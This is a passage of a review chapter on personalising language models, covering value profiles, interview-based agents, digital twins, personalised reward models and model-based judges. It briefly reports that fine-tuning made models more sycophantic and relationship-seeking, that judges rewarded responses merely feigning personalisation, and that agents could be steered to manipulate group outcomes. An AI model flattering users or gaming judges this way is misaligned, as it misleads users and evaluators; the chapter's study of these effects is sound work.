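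## Describing a person by values, interviews or writing

Past ratings predict a person well, but they are hard to interpret. If Grace looked through fifty of her own scores, she would learn little about what a model had inferred from them, and she couldn't easily correct it. A value profile puts the inference into words that she can check, though any summary will leave something out.

### Turning ratings into a paragraph

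*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information is lost when a description of a person's values replaces their ratings. The system uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and lists values and beliefs the person may hold. Its instructions allow it to speculate. For a lenient judge of chatbot conversations, the list might include "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". The decoder reads this profile and a new text, then gives a probability for each possible rating.

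The researchers fine-tuned only the decoder, a Gemma 2 base model with 9 billion parameters. They left the encoder unchanged, partly to keep the profiles in ordinary language. Training both models together could have produced profiles that predict well but mean little to a reader.

They trained the decoder on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. For each test person, the encoder read some of that person's ratings and the decoder predicted the rest. The 2025 competition did not include this kind of test, on new people who have supplied some ratings.

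### Usable information

The study compares descriptions of a person by their usable information, which is the amount by which a description lowers the log loss on test ratings:

usable information = log loss with the text alone − log loss with the text and the description

Suppose the log loss is 0.60 when the decoder uses only the text, 0.50 when it also uses the person's past ratings, and 0.53 when it uses a profile in place of those ratings. The past ratings then contain 0.10 of usable information and the profile 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of it. The typical probability the decoder gives to the person's actual rating rises from 55% to 61% with past ratings, and to 59% with the profile.

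The researchers train a separate decoder for each kind of description to make the comparison fair. The result still depends on the decoder, because a stronger model might extract more information from the same description. This is why the information is called "usable".

### Results on six datasets

The table shows the usable information in each kind of description. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles. "Past ratings" means up to 32 ratings in the prompt, or fewer for datasets with long texts or few ratings.

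| Task | Annotators | Past ratings | Value profile | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey (OpinionQA) | 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 864 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | 160 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 |
| Moral judgements (ValuePrism) | 4,500 | 0.305 | 0.286 | – |
| UK opinions | 259 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
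| Choice between chatbot responses | 1,400 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, too few for reliable comparisons. Each "annotator" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, so a list of values unsurprisingly describes it almost perfectly.

The remaining three datasets are large and come from real people. On toxicity and chatbot safety, past ratings were the most informative, profiles came second, and demographics added almost nothing. On toxicity, past ratings raised accuracy from 70.5% to 76.3% and profiles to 74.8%, while demographics left it at 70.7%. This agrees with *Beyond Demographics*, where attributes also failed to improve predictions for new people.

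On these three datasets, profiles preserved 71% to 76% of the usable information in past ratings, and a profile was about as informative as four to eight ratings placed directly in the prompt. The 71% for DICES probably overstates how much the profiles preserved, because the encoder received far more ratings than the decoder that worked from past ratings. DICES annotators have about 400 ratings each, and the encoder received all of those set aside for it, about 200 on average, while the decoder received at most 16.

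The quality of the encoder also matters. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller Gemma models made predictions worse than the text alone did.

Demographics beat profiles only on the opinion survey, where they include political ideology and party. Ideology alone gave 0.091 of usable information and party gave 0.069, while race, sex, education and income gave at most 0.004 each. The survey asks political questions, and someone who describes themselves as "very conservative" has already summed up many of their opinions. This result is therefore better evidence for describing people by their values than for describing them by age or race. Profiles and demographics together gave 0.158, as much as the past ratings.

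A profile can also supplement past ratings, as the written summaries of annotators' habits did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### Sorting annotators into a few groups

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to look for groups of annotators who judge alike. They picked 100 profiles at random and had the decoder use each one to predict ratings for every text. They then used log loss to measure how well each profile's predictions fit each annotator's ratings.

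Their algorithm then searches for a small set of profiles, say two, that gives the lowest total loss when each annotator is paired with the best-fitting one. It swaps one profile at a time for whichever candidate lowers the total most, and stops when no swap lowers it further. A new person joins the group whose profile best explains their ratings. Unlike most earlier clustering methods, it works even if no two annotators rated the same text.

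Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA (56% in the paper's detailed results). Eight groups preserved 93% and 77%. On DICES, picking one of eight ready-made profiles therefore predicted people's ratings better than writing a new profile for each person. This is probably because the algorithm checks each profile against the person's ratings, whereas the encoder writes a profile without checking that it fits.

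The two DICES profiles describe a tolerant judge and a sensitive one, so much of what the decoder learns about a person may be how lenient they are. When the researchers used four groups, people of different ages, genders, races, education levels and countries were spread almost evenly across them. On OpinionQA, one of the two groups was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal, although the encoder was not given anyone's political affiliation.

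Other disagreements don't reduce to a few types. On the toxicity ratings, two groups preserved nothing and eight preserved 46%.

### Inferring one value from others

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues used direct statements of people's values, which ratings of comments reveal only indirectly. They converted 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", and recorded which statements each of 93,000 people had chosen. They then gave a model up to 200 of a person's statements and had it predict that person's answers to 39 other questions. The table shows accuracy for 800 test people when the answers were grouped into broad options, which made chance accuracy about 45%.

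| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Always the world's most common answer | 65.0% |
| Majority answer of the most similar people | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 200 statements | 74.7% |

The 200 statements seem to have improved GPT-4o's predictions a good deal compared with giving it nothing. But its predictions were still worse than those of a rule that ignores the person. GPT-4o lacked information about how common each answer is, and the statements only partly made up for that.

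Fine-tuning supplied this knowledge and also taught the model which opinions go together. The gain of about ten points over always guessing the most common answer is a fairer estimate of what the statements contribute. A simple statistical method scored nearly as high by finding the survey respondents who shared the most answers with the test person and predicting their majority view. But it searched about 92,000 people, while the model trained on only 1,600 people per question. With only 1,600 people to search, the statistical method scored 70.4%.

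The benefit also depended on the topic. The 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values from 37% to 73%, but left it at 58% on economic values. Someone's belief in life after death is a good clue to how often they pray, and the survey apparently contains fewer such clues to their views on the economy.

### Agents built from interviews

An interview can bring up topics that no questionnaire covers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as the person interviewed. The study is now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

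The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants answered them again two weeks later.

| Source of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
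| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics was hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and using both the interview and survey answers closed two thirds. The fine-tuned model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, but it scored 62.2% when given only demographics, so most of its success depended on detailed information about each person.

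The first version of this study became known for agents that were 85% as accurate as the participants. This figure is the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists several such figures, including 0.88 for a later dataset of survey answers. They sound better than they are, because always giving the most common answer in the table scores 0.75 by the same calculation.

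Much of the interview was unnecessary for prediction. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it only to 68.7%.

The interviews didn't help predict how people played five economic games, including one where they decided how much money to share with a stranger. The predictions had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as guessing the average choice. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to how they act when money is at stake. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

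### Digital twins and new questions

A digital twin is a language model that is given a large record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the idea in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their sample was 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

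Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with the distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The correlation measures whether the twins get the differences between people right on each question.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
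|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Predictions based on more than 500 of a person's answers were no closer to what the person said than predictions based on 14 demographic facts, but they were somewhat better at ranking people. For example, suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full records predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second model ranks the two people correctly.

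Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed these predictions and those of three other studies. They compared each model with a rule that predicts the average answer of the other participants. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They found six earlier studies that had compared predictions with individual people's answers to several questions, but none reported a comparison with this rule.

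The failure isn't mainly due to people's inconsistency. Using questions that participants had answered twice, Ahn and colleagues divided the variation around each question's average:

- **Noise**: 38.8% changed from one occasion to the next.
- **A general tendency**: 6.4% came from people who consistently give higher or lower answers than others.
- **Question-specific opinions**: 54.8% came from lasting views on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less.

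The model captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific opinions. These proportions come from a broad survey and may not hold for ratings of texts. In the small hate speech experiment described earlier, noise accounted for a much larger share of the differences between people. Leniency also probably matters more when every question requires the same kind of judgement.

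Some of the information missing from the language model's predictions was in the records. A regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variation around the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting.

### When a richer description helps

The interview agents clearly beat the most common answer, while the digital twins lost to the average, probably in part because the interviews were more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The digital twins had to predict reactions to new situations from personality tests and puzzles. Ahn and colleagues found the same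 contrast within one dataset. What the model captured about people's specific opinions accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the average on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions.

The content of the training data seems to matter in a similar way. Fine-tuning worked for Park, Jiang, Sorensen and their colleagues, who trained on other people's answers to the same questions or the same kind of task. One version of the digital twins used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers to different questions. Its answers varied almost as much as real people's, but it captured less than half as much of the participants' specific opinions as the original model did.

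This suggests that a profile based on Grace's email ratings should predict her other email ratings better than her life story would. Park and colleagues didn't test whether interviews predict how people rate texts, so this is still untested.

### Learning a vector from someone's posts

Many people who have never rated texts for researchers or been interviewed have written hundreds of posts online. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) represent a person with 128 numbers learned from such posts. For each person in the training data, they adjust the numbers to maximize the probability that a frozen language model assigns to that person's posts. A small network, the adapter, converts the numbers into 24 vectors that are placed before the prompt and work like an instruction without words. Training also requires a person's own numbers to make their posts more probable than someone else's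 numbers do, because otherwise the adapter could learn one general instruction for everybody.

Another network estimates a new person's numbers from their posts, and about 30 seconds of further adjustment improves the estimate. The researchers then asked the model interview questions, such as what it would do in its first ten minutes at a party where it knew only one person. A classifier trained on real people's posts assigned a personality type to the answers.

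On the four Myers-Briggs dimensions, such as introversion versus extraversion, the answers matched the person's type with an AUC of 0.782, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternative, putting five of the person's posts in the prompt, reached 0.656. Using another randomly chosen person's numbers lowered the score to 0.468, so the method transfers information specific to the individual.

It is less clear that this is personality. Forum users had chosen their own Myers-Briggs labels, and the classifier may respond partly to topic or vocabulary. On the Big Five traits, which have better scientific support, every method did poorly and this one was not consistently better than the others. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), most models' predictions of personality scores from a person's text also stayed close to the population average.

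Writing is probably the weak point. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) gave models the detailed personality test results of 290 people and had them write life stories in character. Other models could recover the test scores from these stories with a correlation of 0.75. Studies of text that people wrote or spoke themselves report correlations of only about 0.37 to 0.53. Models can express a personality described to them, but people's ordinary writing reveals much less of their personality. Cho and Cheong also didn't test whether their vectors predict how a person judges other people's texts.

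### Reading and correcting a profile

Unlike a vector of 128 numbers, a value profile is something Grace can check, provided that the decoder uses its words in their ordinary sense. To test whether it does, Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same text, and asked Gemini to match each prediction to its profile. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. The decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when it put the collective good first.

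So if Grace changed a line in her profile, the predictions would probably move in the direction she expected. But the test used the most extreme pairs, and no people took part. Nobody has yet shown that annotators recognise themselves in their profiles, or that their corrections make predictions more accurate.

Corrections may well be needed, because different values can lead to the same ratings. If Grace rates a crude joke about a politician as harmless, the encoder may infer that she values free speech when she just dislikes the politician. Some lines in a profile may also be uninformative. The claim that the annotator puts intention before impact appears in both the tolerant and the sensitive DICES profiles, so it can't be what separates the two groups.

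Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might write their own profiles, which would let them decide what to reveal. But Park and colleagues found that a paragraph participants wrote about themselves predicted their answers no better than demographics did. Those paragraphs were short and general, and people asked specifically what they find offensive might write more useful ones.

Privacy is the hardest problem to solve by editing a profile. The OpinionQA groups show that a profile can reveal someone's politics even if they never stated them, and Grace can only delete an inference that she can see. Interviews reveal even more, and Park and colleagues have not released the ones they collected. Cho and Cheong warn that their vectors could be used to impersonate or profile people without consent, and they have kept those of real individuals private.

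Storing only a person's group would expose less about them than storing an individual profile. On DICES, a developer could use eight groups and predict people's judgements at least as well as with individual profiles. On the toxicity ratings, storing only groups would lose about 40% of the information in individual profiles.

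## From predicting judgements to writing responses for individuals

A developer who can predict how Grace would rate a response can use the prediction to choose one for her. The simplest way is to have a language model write ten responses, predict her rating of each, and send her the one with the highest predicted rating. The predictions come from a personalised reward model, which takes a prompt, a response and some information about the user, and returns a score. A developer can also train the language model on these scores instead of a pooled reward, so that it learns to write what this user prefers.

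A model can predict a person's ratings well and still be poor at choosing responses for them. Suppose Grace is lenient and rates everything one point above average. Knowing this improves predictions of her ratings, but it doesn't change which response she is predicted to rate highest, because every response gets the same extra point. Much of what models learn from a person's past ratings may be leniency, which doesn't help them choose a response. To choose well for Grace, the reward model has to learn what she in particular likes, such as blunt advice.

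A rough calculation shows how much prediction accuracy improves the chosen response. Suppose Grace's true ratings of the ten responses and the model's predictions both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *ρ*. The response with the highest predicted rating is then, on average, 1.54*ρ* standard deviations better than a random one. A pooled reward model already achieves part of this gain because people agree about a lot. If personalisation raises *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.6, the chosen response improves by only 0.15 standard deviations.

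Some methods don't use a learned reward. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score each candidate response on attributes such as care, fairness and authority, then pick the candidate closest to a target profile. If Grace's target is 0.9 for care and 0.2 for authority, a response with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.14 away and one with 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.86 away, so she gets the first. The choice is easy to inspect, but someone has to decide which attributes matter and find out Grace's targets.

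### Learning a new user's reward from a few comparisons

Training a separate reward model for each user would take thousands of comparisons per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid this by assuming that everyone's reward is a different mix of the same few ingredients:

*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *λ<sub>i1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + … + *λ<sub>iJ</sub>φ<sub>J</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

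Each base function *φ* scores response *y* to prompt *x*, and the weights *λ* belong to user *i*. Suppose two base functions measure detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 and 0 on them, and response B scores 0 and 1. If Grace's weights are 0.5 and 2, A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks B 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 picks A 92% of the time. In practice, the method learns unnamed base functions and the training users' weights from comparisons that record who made each choice.

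For a new user, the system only has to learn the weights. It shows the user two responses, updates the weights after each choice, and selects the next pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Ten to twenty choices are enough. A separate technique then steers the language model, without retraining it, towards responses that score highly under this user's reward function. Real users preferred the results to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Some of that preference may not come from personalization, since a reward model also pushes responses towards qualities that nearly everybody likes. Comparing the results with responses written for a different user would show how much does.

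*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum but trains it for new users. During training, its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), adjusts a user's weights by a single step using a small part of that user's comparisons, then tests the result on the user's other comparisons. It then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the single step works better next time. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more in training.

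Cai and colleagues tested MRM on people whose data they had kept out of training, using two datasets. PRISM contains conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and the other contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each new user first supplied some judgements, from roughly three conversations in PRISM or 50 comparisons of summaries. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted their other choices.

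| Reward model | PRISM | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all users | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Weighted sum, ordinary training | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM with a newer underlying model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The gain over the pooled model is at most one point on PRISM and two on the summaries, and part of it comes from the newer underlying model. Several other personalised methods did no better on PRISM than the pooled model. Three conversations may contain too little information about a person.

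MRM was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest scores. Each person had few test comparisons, so this group will include many people whose scores were low by chance. The 38% figure therefore doesn't mean that MRM had learned these users' preferences backwards.

### What people choose when the model is personalised to them

Accuracy on old comparisons doesn't establish that people like the responses a personalised model writes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked the people themselves. They invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

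- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM preferences, pooled
- the same model after a version of DPO that also learns a vector for each person
- a Llama model whose prompt described the person, either by demographics or with a summary of their PRISM data written by GPT-4o

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard model and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the model with personal vectors was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences, so most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group of people rather than on the particular person.

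This is the most direct evidence on whether personalisation works, and it is discouraging, though the experiment was a hard test. The preferences were two years old and came from a handful of conversations per person, and the original responses were limited to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in style. A larger model with more recent data might do better.

The description in the prompt also helped less than one might expect, and including a summary of the person's preferences made little difference compared with giving only demographics. Two studies from November 2026 report much better results from prompting, but neither had people judge responses written for them.

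### Advice matched to a person's values

The first of the two studies is about advice, where there is often no correct answer and a good response depends on what the person cares about. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) represents each person by 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security, tradition and caring for others. These profiles come from a 57-item questionnaire, unlike the text profiles in the previous section, which a model infers from ratings. Each item describes someone, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them. Subtracting the respondent's average rating from their score for each value makes the score positive for values they rate above their average and negative for the rest.

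The researchers started with a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans and picked 152 people whose profiles differed as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, each ending in an open request for advice. Other models checked the dilemmas and labelled the values involved.

Most of a person's values have no bearing on a given dilemma, so the method selects a few. A model labels each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies this by the value's importance to the person:

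*s<sub>v</sub>* = *u<sub>v</sub>* × *r<sub>v</sub>*

Suppose Grace asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill.

| Value | Importance to Grace (*u*) | Relevance (*r*) | Product (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for others | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tradition | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The two values with the highest products, caring and achievement, become the targets. Tradition is not a target, although it matters more to Grace than achievement does. The prompt also includes an instruction to give less weight to security, which is relevant but unimportant to her. If Grace cared about only one of the relevant values, the rule, taken literally, would make an irrelevant value her second target, because an irrelevant value scores 0, which is higher than any negative product.

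Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using this information with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Targeted prompting names the two values in the prompt. Activation steering computes the difference between the model's internal activations on responses that do and don't express a value, then adds that difference to the activations while the model writes. LoRA-DPO trains a small LoRA adapter for each value, using DPO on the same kind of response pairs. One baseline gave the model no information about the person, another gave it their age, gender, politics and ethnicity, and a third gave it their full profile of 19 values.

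In the results table, the match is a rank correlation between the person's priorities and the values expressed in the response, counting only values relevant to the dilemma. The divergence also accounts for how strongly each value is expressed, and a lower divergence is better. The logic score, from 1 to 5, measures how well the reasoning supports the recommendation.

| Method | Match | Divergence | Logic |
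|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| No information | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |

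Demographics added almost nothing, as in most of the experiments on predicting judgements. Two well-chosen values worked better than all 19. The order was the same for a Gemini model (0.354 for the targeted prompt, 0.214 for the full profile, 0.067 for demographics and 0.064 for no information). The methods worked best for people who put care and tolerance first, and worst for those who prioritise power or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training biases the model towards caring, cautious advice.

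Every score in the table comes from a model. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value, and GPT-4o rated the logic. The 152 people supplied their questionnaire answers but never saw the advice. The researchers chose not to have them rate it because people asked whether a response reflects their values may instead judge how well written it is. But the test then partly measures whether a model follows instructions, because the targeted prompt includes an instruction to stress two values and GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly the response expresses them.

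Two smaller studies compared the judges with human readers. In one, 51 people rated the values in responses written with and without the targeted prompt. The prompt raised their ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 6, a statistically significant but small change. Their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the model judge's. This study didn't include LoRA-DPO or activation steering, so nobody has checked the two highest matches in the table against human readers. In the other study, 52 people rated the logic of responses. They gave LoRA-DPO with a targeted prompt 3.88, higher than the model judge's 3.41.

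It is also unclear whether people want advice that reflects their priorities. Someone who puts achievement first may ask for advice because they tend to neglect everything else.

### Routing each request to the right model

Values matter most in advice, but people also have simpler tastes, such as whether they like tables. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates what a company could gain by using these tastes to choose which model's response a user gets, a technique called routing.

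Their data come from Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. From 115,396 votes, they estimated how much people value accuracy, length, formatting and other features, and how much these preferences vary. Accuracy matters most on average. People often have opposite preferences about style. For example, 42% prefer a response without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table, and 46% dislike emoji.

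The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes and collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts. The table shows how often, by these estimates, a user would prefer each method's response to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| How the system chooses a response | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| From ten responses, given the prompt | 54% |
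| From ten responses, given the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| From ten responses, given the prompt and 40 of the user's past choices | 60% |
| Picks a model before it responds, given the prompt and 40 past choices | 54% |
| Tells Gemini the user's tastes in the prompt | 68% |
| Combines routing with prompts that state the user's tastes | 77% |

The last two figures come from a smaller test with 100 prompts, in which routing by the prompt and the user's tastes again reached 65%. Up to four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers, therefore did about as well as choosing among ten models. But 42% of the gain from these instructions came from adding links for users who like them, and a link counts in the estimates whether or not it works. If links counted for nothing, instructions would win 61% of the time and routing 64%.

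Choosing among ten responses from Gemini alone, based on the user's tastes, produced about two thirds of the gain from routing among different models. This takes considerable computation, since the system has to write ten responses to deliver one. Picking the model in advance avoids the extra computation but loses most of the benefit. The system is poor at predicting how each model will respond to a prompt, and the same model's responses also vary from one attempt to the next.

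All these win rates are predictions, and the researchers collected no new votes. They also treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so the data can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. If someone wanted a table for one question but not for the next, this would count as a difference between people. Fradkin and colleagues assume that tastes persist across prompts. In the small hate speech experiment covered earlier, inconsistency accounted for more of the variation than lasting differences between people, so the real gains from routing could be much smaller than predicted.

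### Whether a model can judge personalisation

Asking people is slow, so most research on personalised responses relies on models as judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real chatbot conversations to compare five models with human raters at each stage of personalisation.

The first stage is to infer facts about a user from past conversations. Models often inferred too much, for instance that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request. The second stage is to decide which facts should affect the next response. Human raters marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. This may be one reason Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better results from two values than from 19.

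In the final stage, raters compared personalised responses with generic ones. They judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be equal to or worse than the generic ones, even though the models had received only facts that people considered relevant. Model judges gave higher scores than people did, and the best judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37. Several model judges rewarded responses that mentioned a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning...") without otherwise adapting to it. The human raters were largely indifferent to such mentions.

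The low correlation is a less serious problem than it seems, because the human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. They were judging what strangers would like, which is hard for anyone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

Judges can also reward responses that only appear personalised. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to act as if it knew the user well raised the personalisation score a judge gave it by 369%, although the model had no information about the user. Giving the judge a profile to check against reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Judges also overlook missing personalisation. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested this on only 36 responses that should have used information about the user but didn't. Two human annotators each recognised 94.4% of them, while the best model judge recognised 63.9%.

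*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a much better result. Its judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of 419 comparisons. The annotators were nine graduate students in computer science, who saw a user's profile and picked the response they found more personalised and useful. Some responses came from models before fine-tuning and others from models after it, so many comparisons may have been easy. The majority vote also pools the annotators' judgements, and the users again did not judge the responses.

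Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted individual choices far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare two methods on average, as long as neither benefits from the judge's bias towards visible personalisation, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular response suits Grace.

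### Agents that speak for people

When a decision applies to everybody, a system can't give each person the outcome they prefer, but it can still represent each person in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that briefly interview someone and then argue for that person's views in a group.

Their main experiment compared three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, with 746 American participants. Participants spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single AI.

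Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire after each process. By the same calculation, the figure is 58% when participants compared the three processes directly and 40% for ratings made during the discussions. Participants generally agreed that their agent represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

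In this experiment, unlike in most work on personalised responses, the people themselves did the judging, although they judged the process. Each participant was the only human in the discussion, so the experiment couldn't test whether agents represent a real group's disagreements fairly. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent moved the final budget closer to its user's wishes if the user had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain influence at others' expense, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

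### Personalisation and pluralism

As Wu and Bodhwani argue, serving individuals well differs from representing a population. Suppose 90 of a city's 100 residents want more car-free streets and ten, who have limited mobility, don't. A model that predicts everyone is in favour is right about 90% of residents but doesn't represent the ten who are opposed.

Perfect predictions would fix this error but leave two problems. If an assistant gives all 100 residents the answer that suits them, each may be satisfied without learning that others disagree, or why. With Overton pluralism, every resident's answer would include the case for exemptions. The city also has to choose one plan, and knowing everyone's preferences doesn't settle how to weigh them.

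### Objections and limits

**Privacy.** Personalisation requires a record of the person, and a value profile is sensitive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think one should be used only with informed consent that the person can withdraw. Participants in *PRISM-X* favoured methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from chat history or demographics. Asking also avoids false inferences, such as the one about learning French. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a few instructions about style achieve much of the benefit of personalisation. If so, users could write these instructions themselves, and the company would not need a hidden profile.

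Consent may protect people less if personalisation changes what they are willing to reveal. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, or had no information about them. Most changes over the five days, including how close people felt to the chatbot, came from repeated use rather than personalisation. But personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice.

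**Reinforcing a user's views.** A system that learns what Grace likes may learn to agree with her. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that this could polarise society, and that people with more technical skill may benefit most. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. This also happened with the model trained on pooled preferences, so rewarding what people like in the short term seems to be a cause even without personalisation.

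One approach is to personalise the style of a response but not its facts. In the experiments by Fradkin and colleagues, instructions about links, emoji, tables and length barely changed how accurate the responses were judged to be. Values are harder to separate from substance, because stressing one consideration means saying less about another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is probably more persuasive, which would help anyone who wants to manipulate that person. Akbulut and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of this effect. One found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while the other found that tailoring political arguments had only a small effect.

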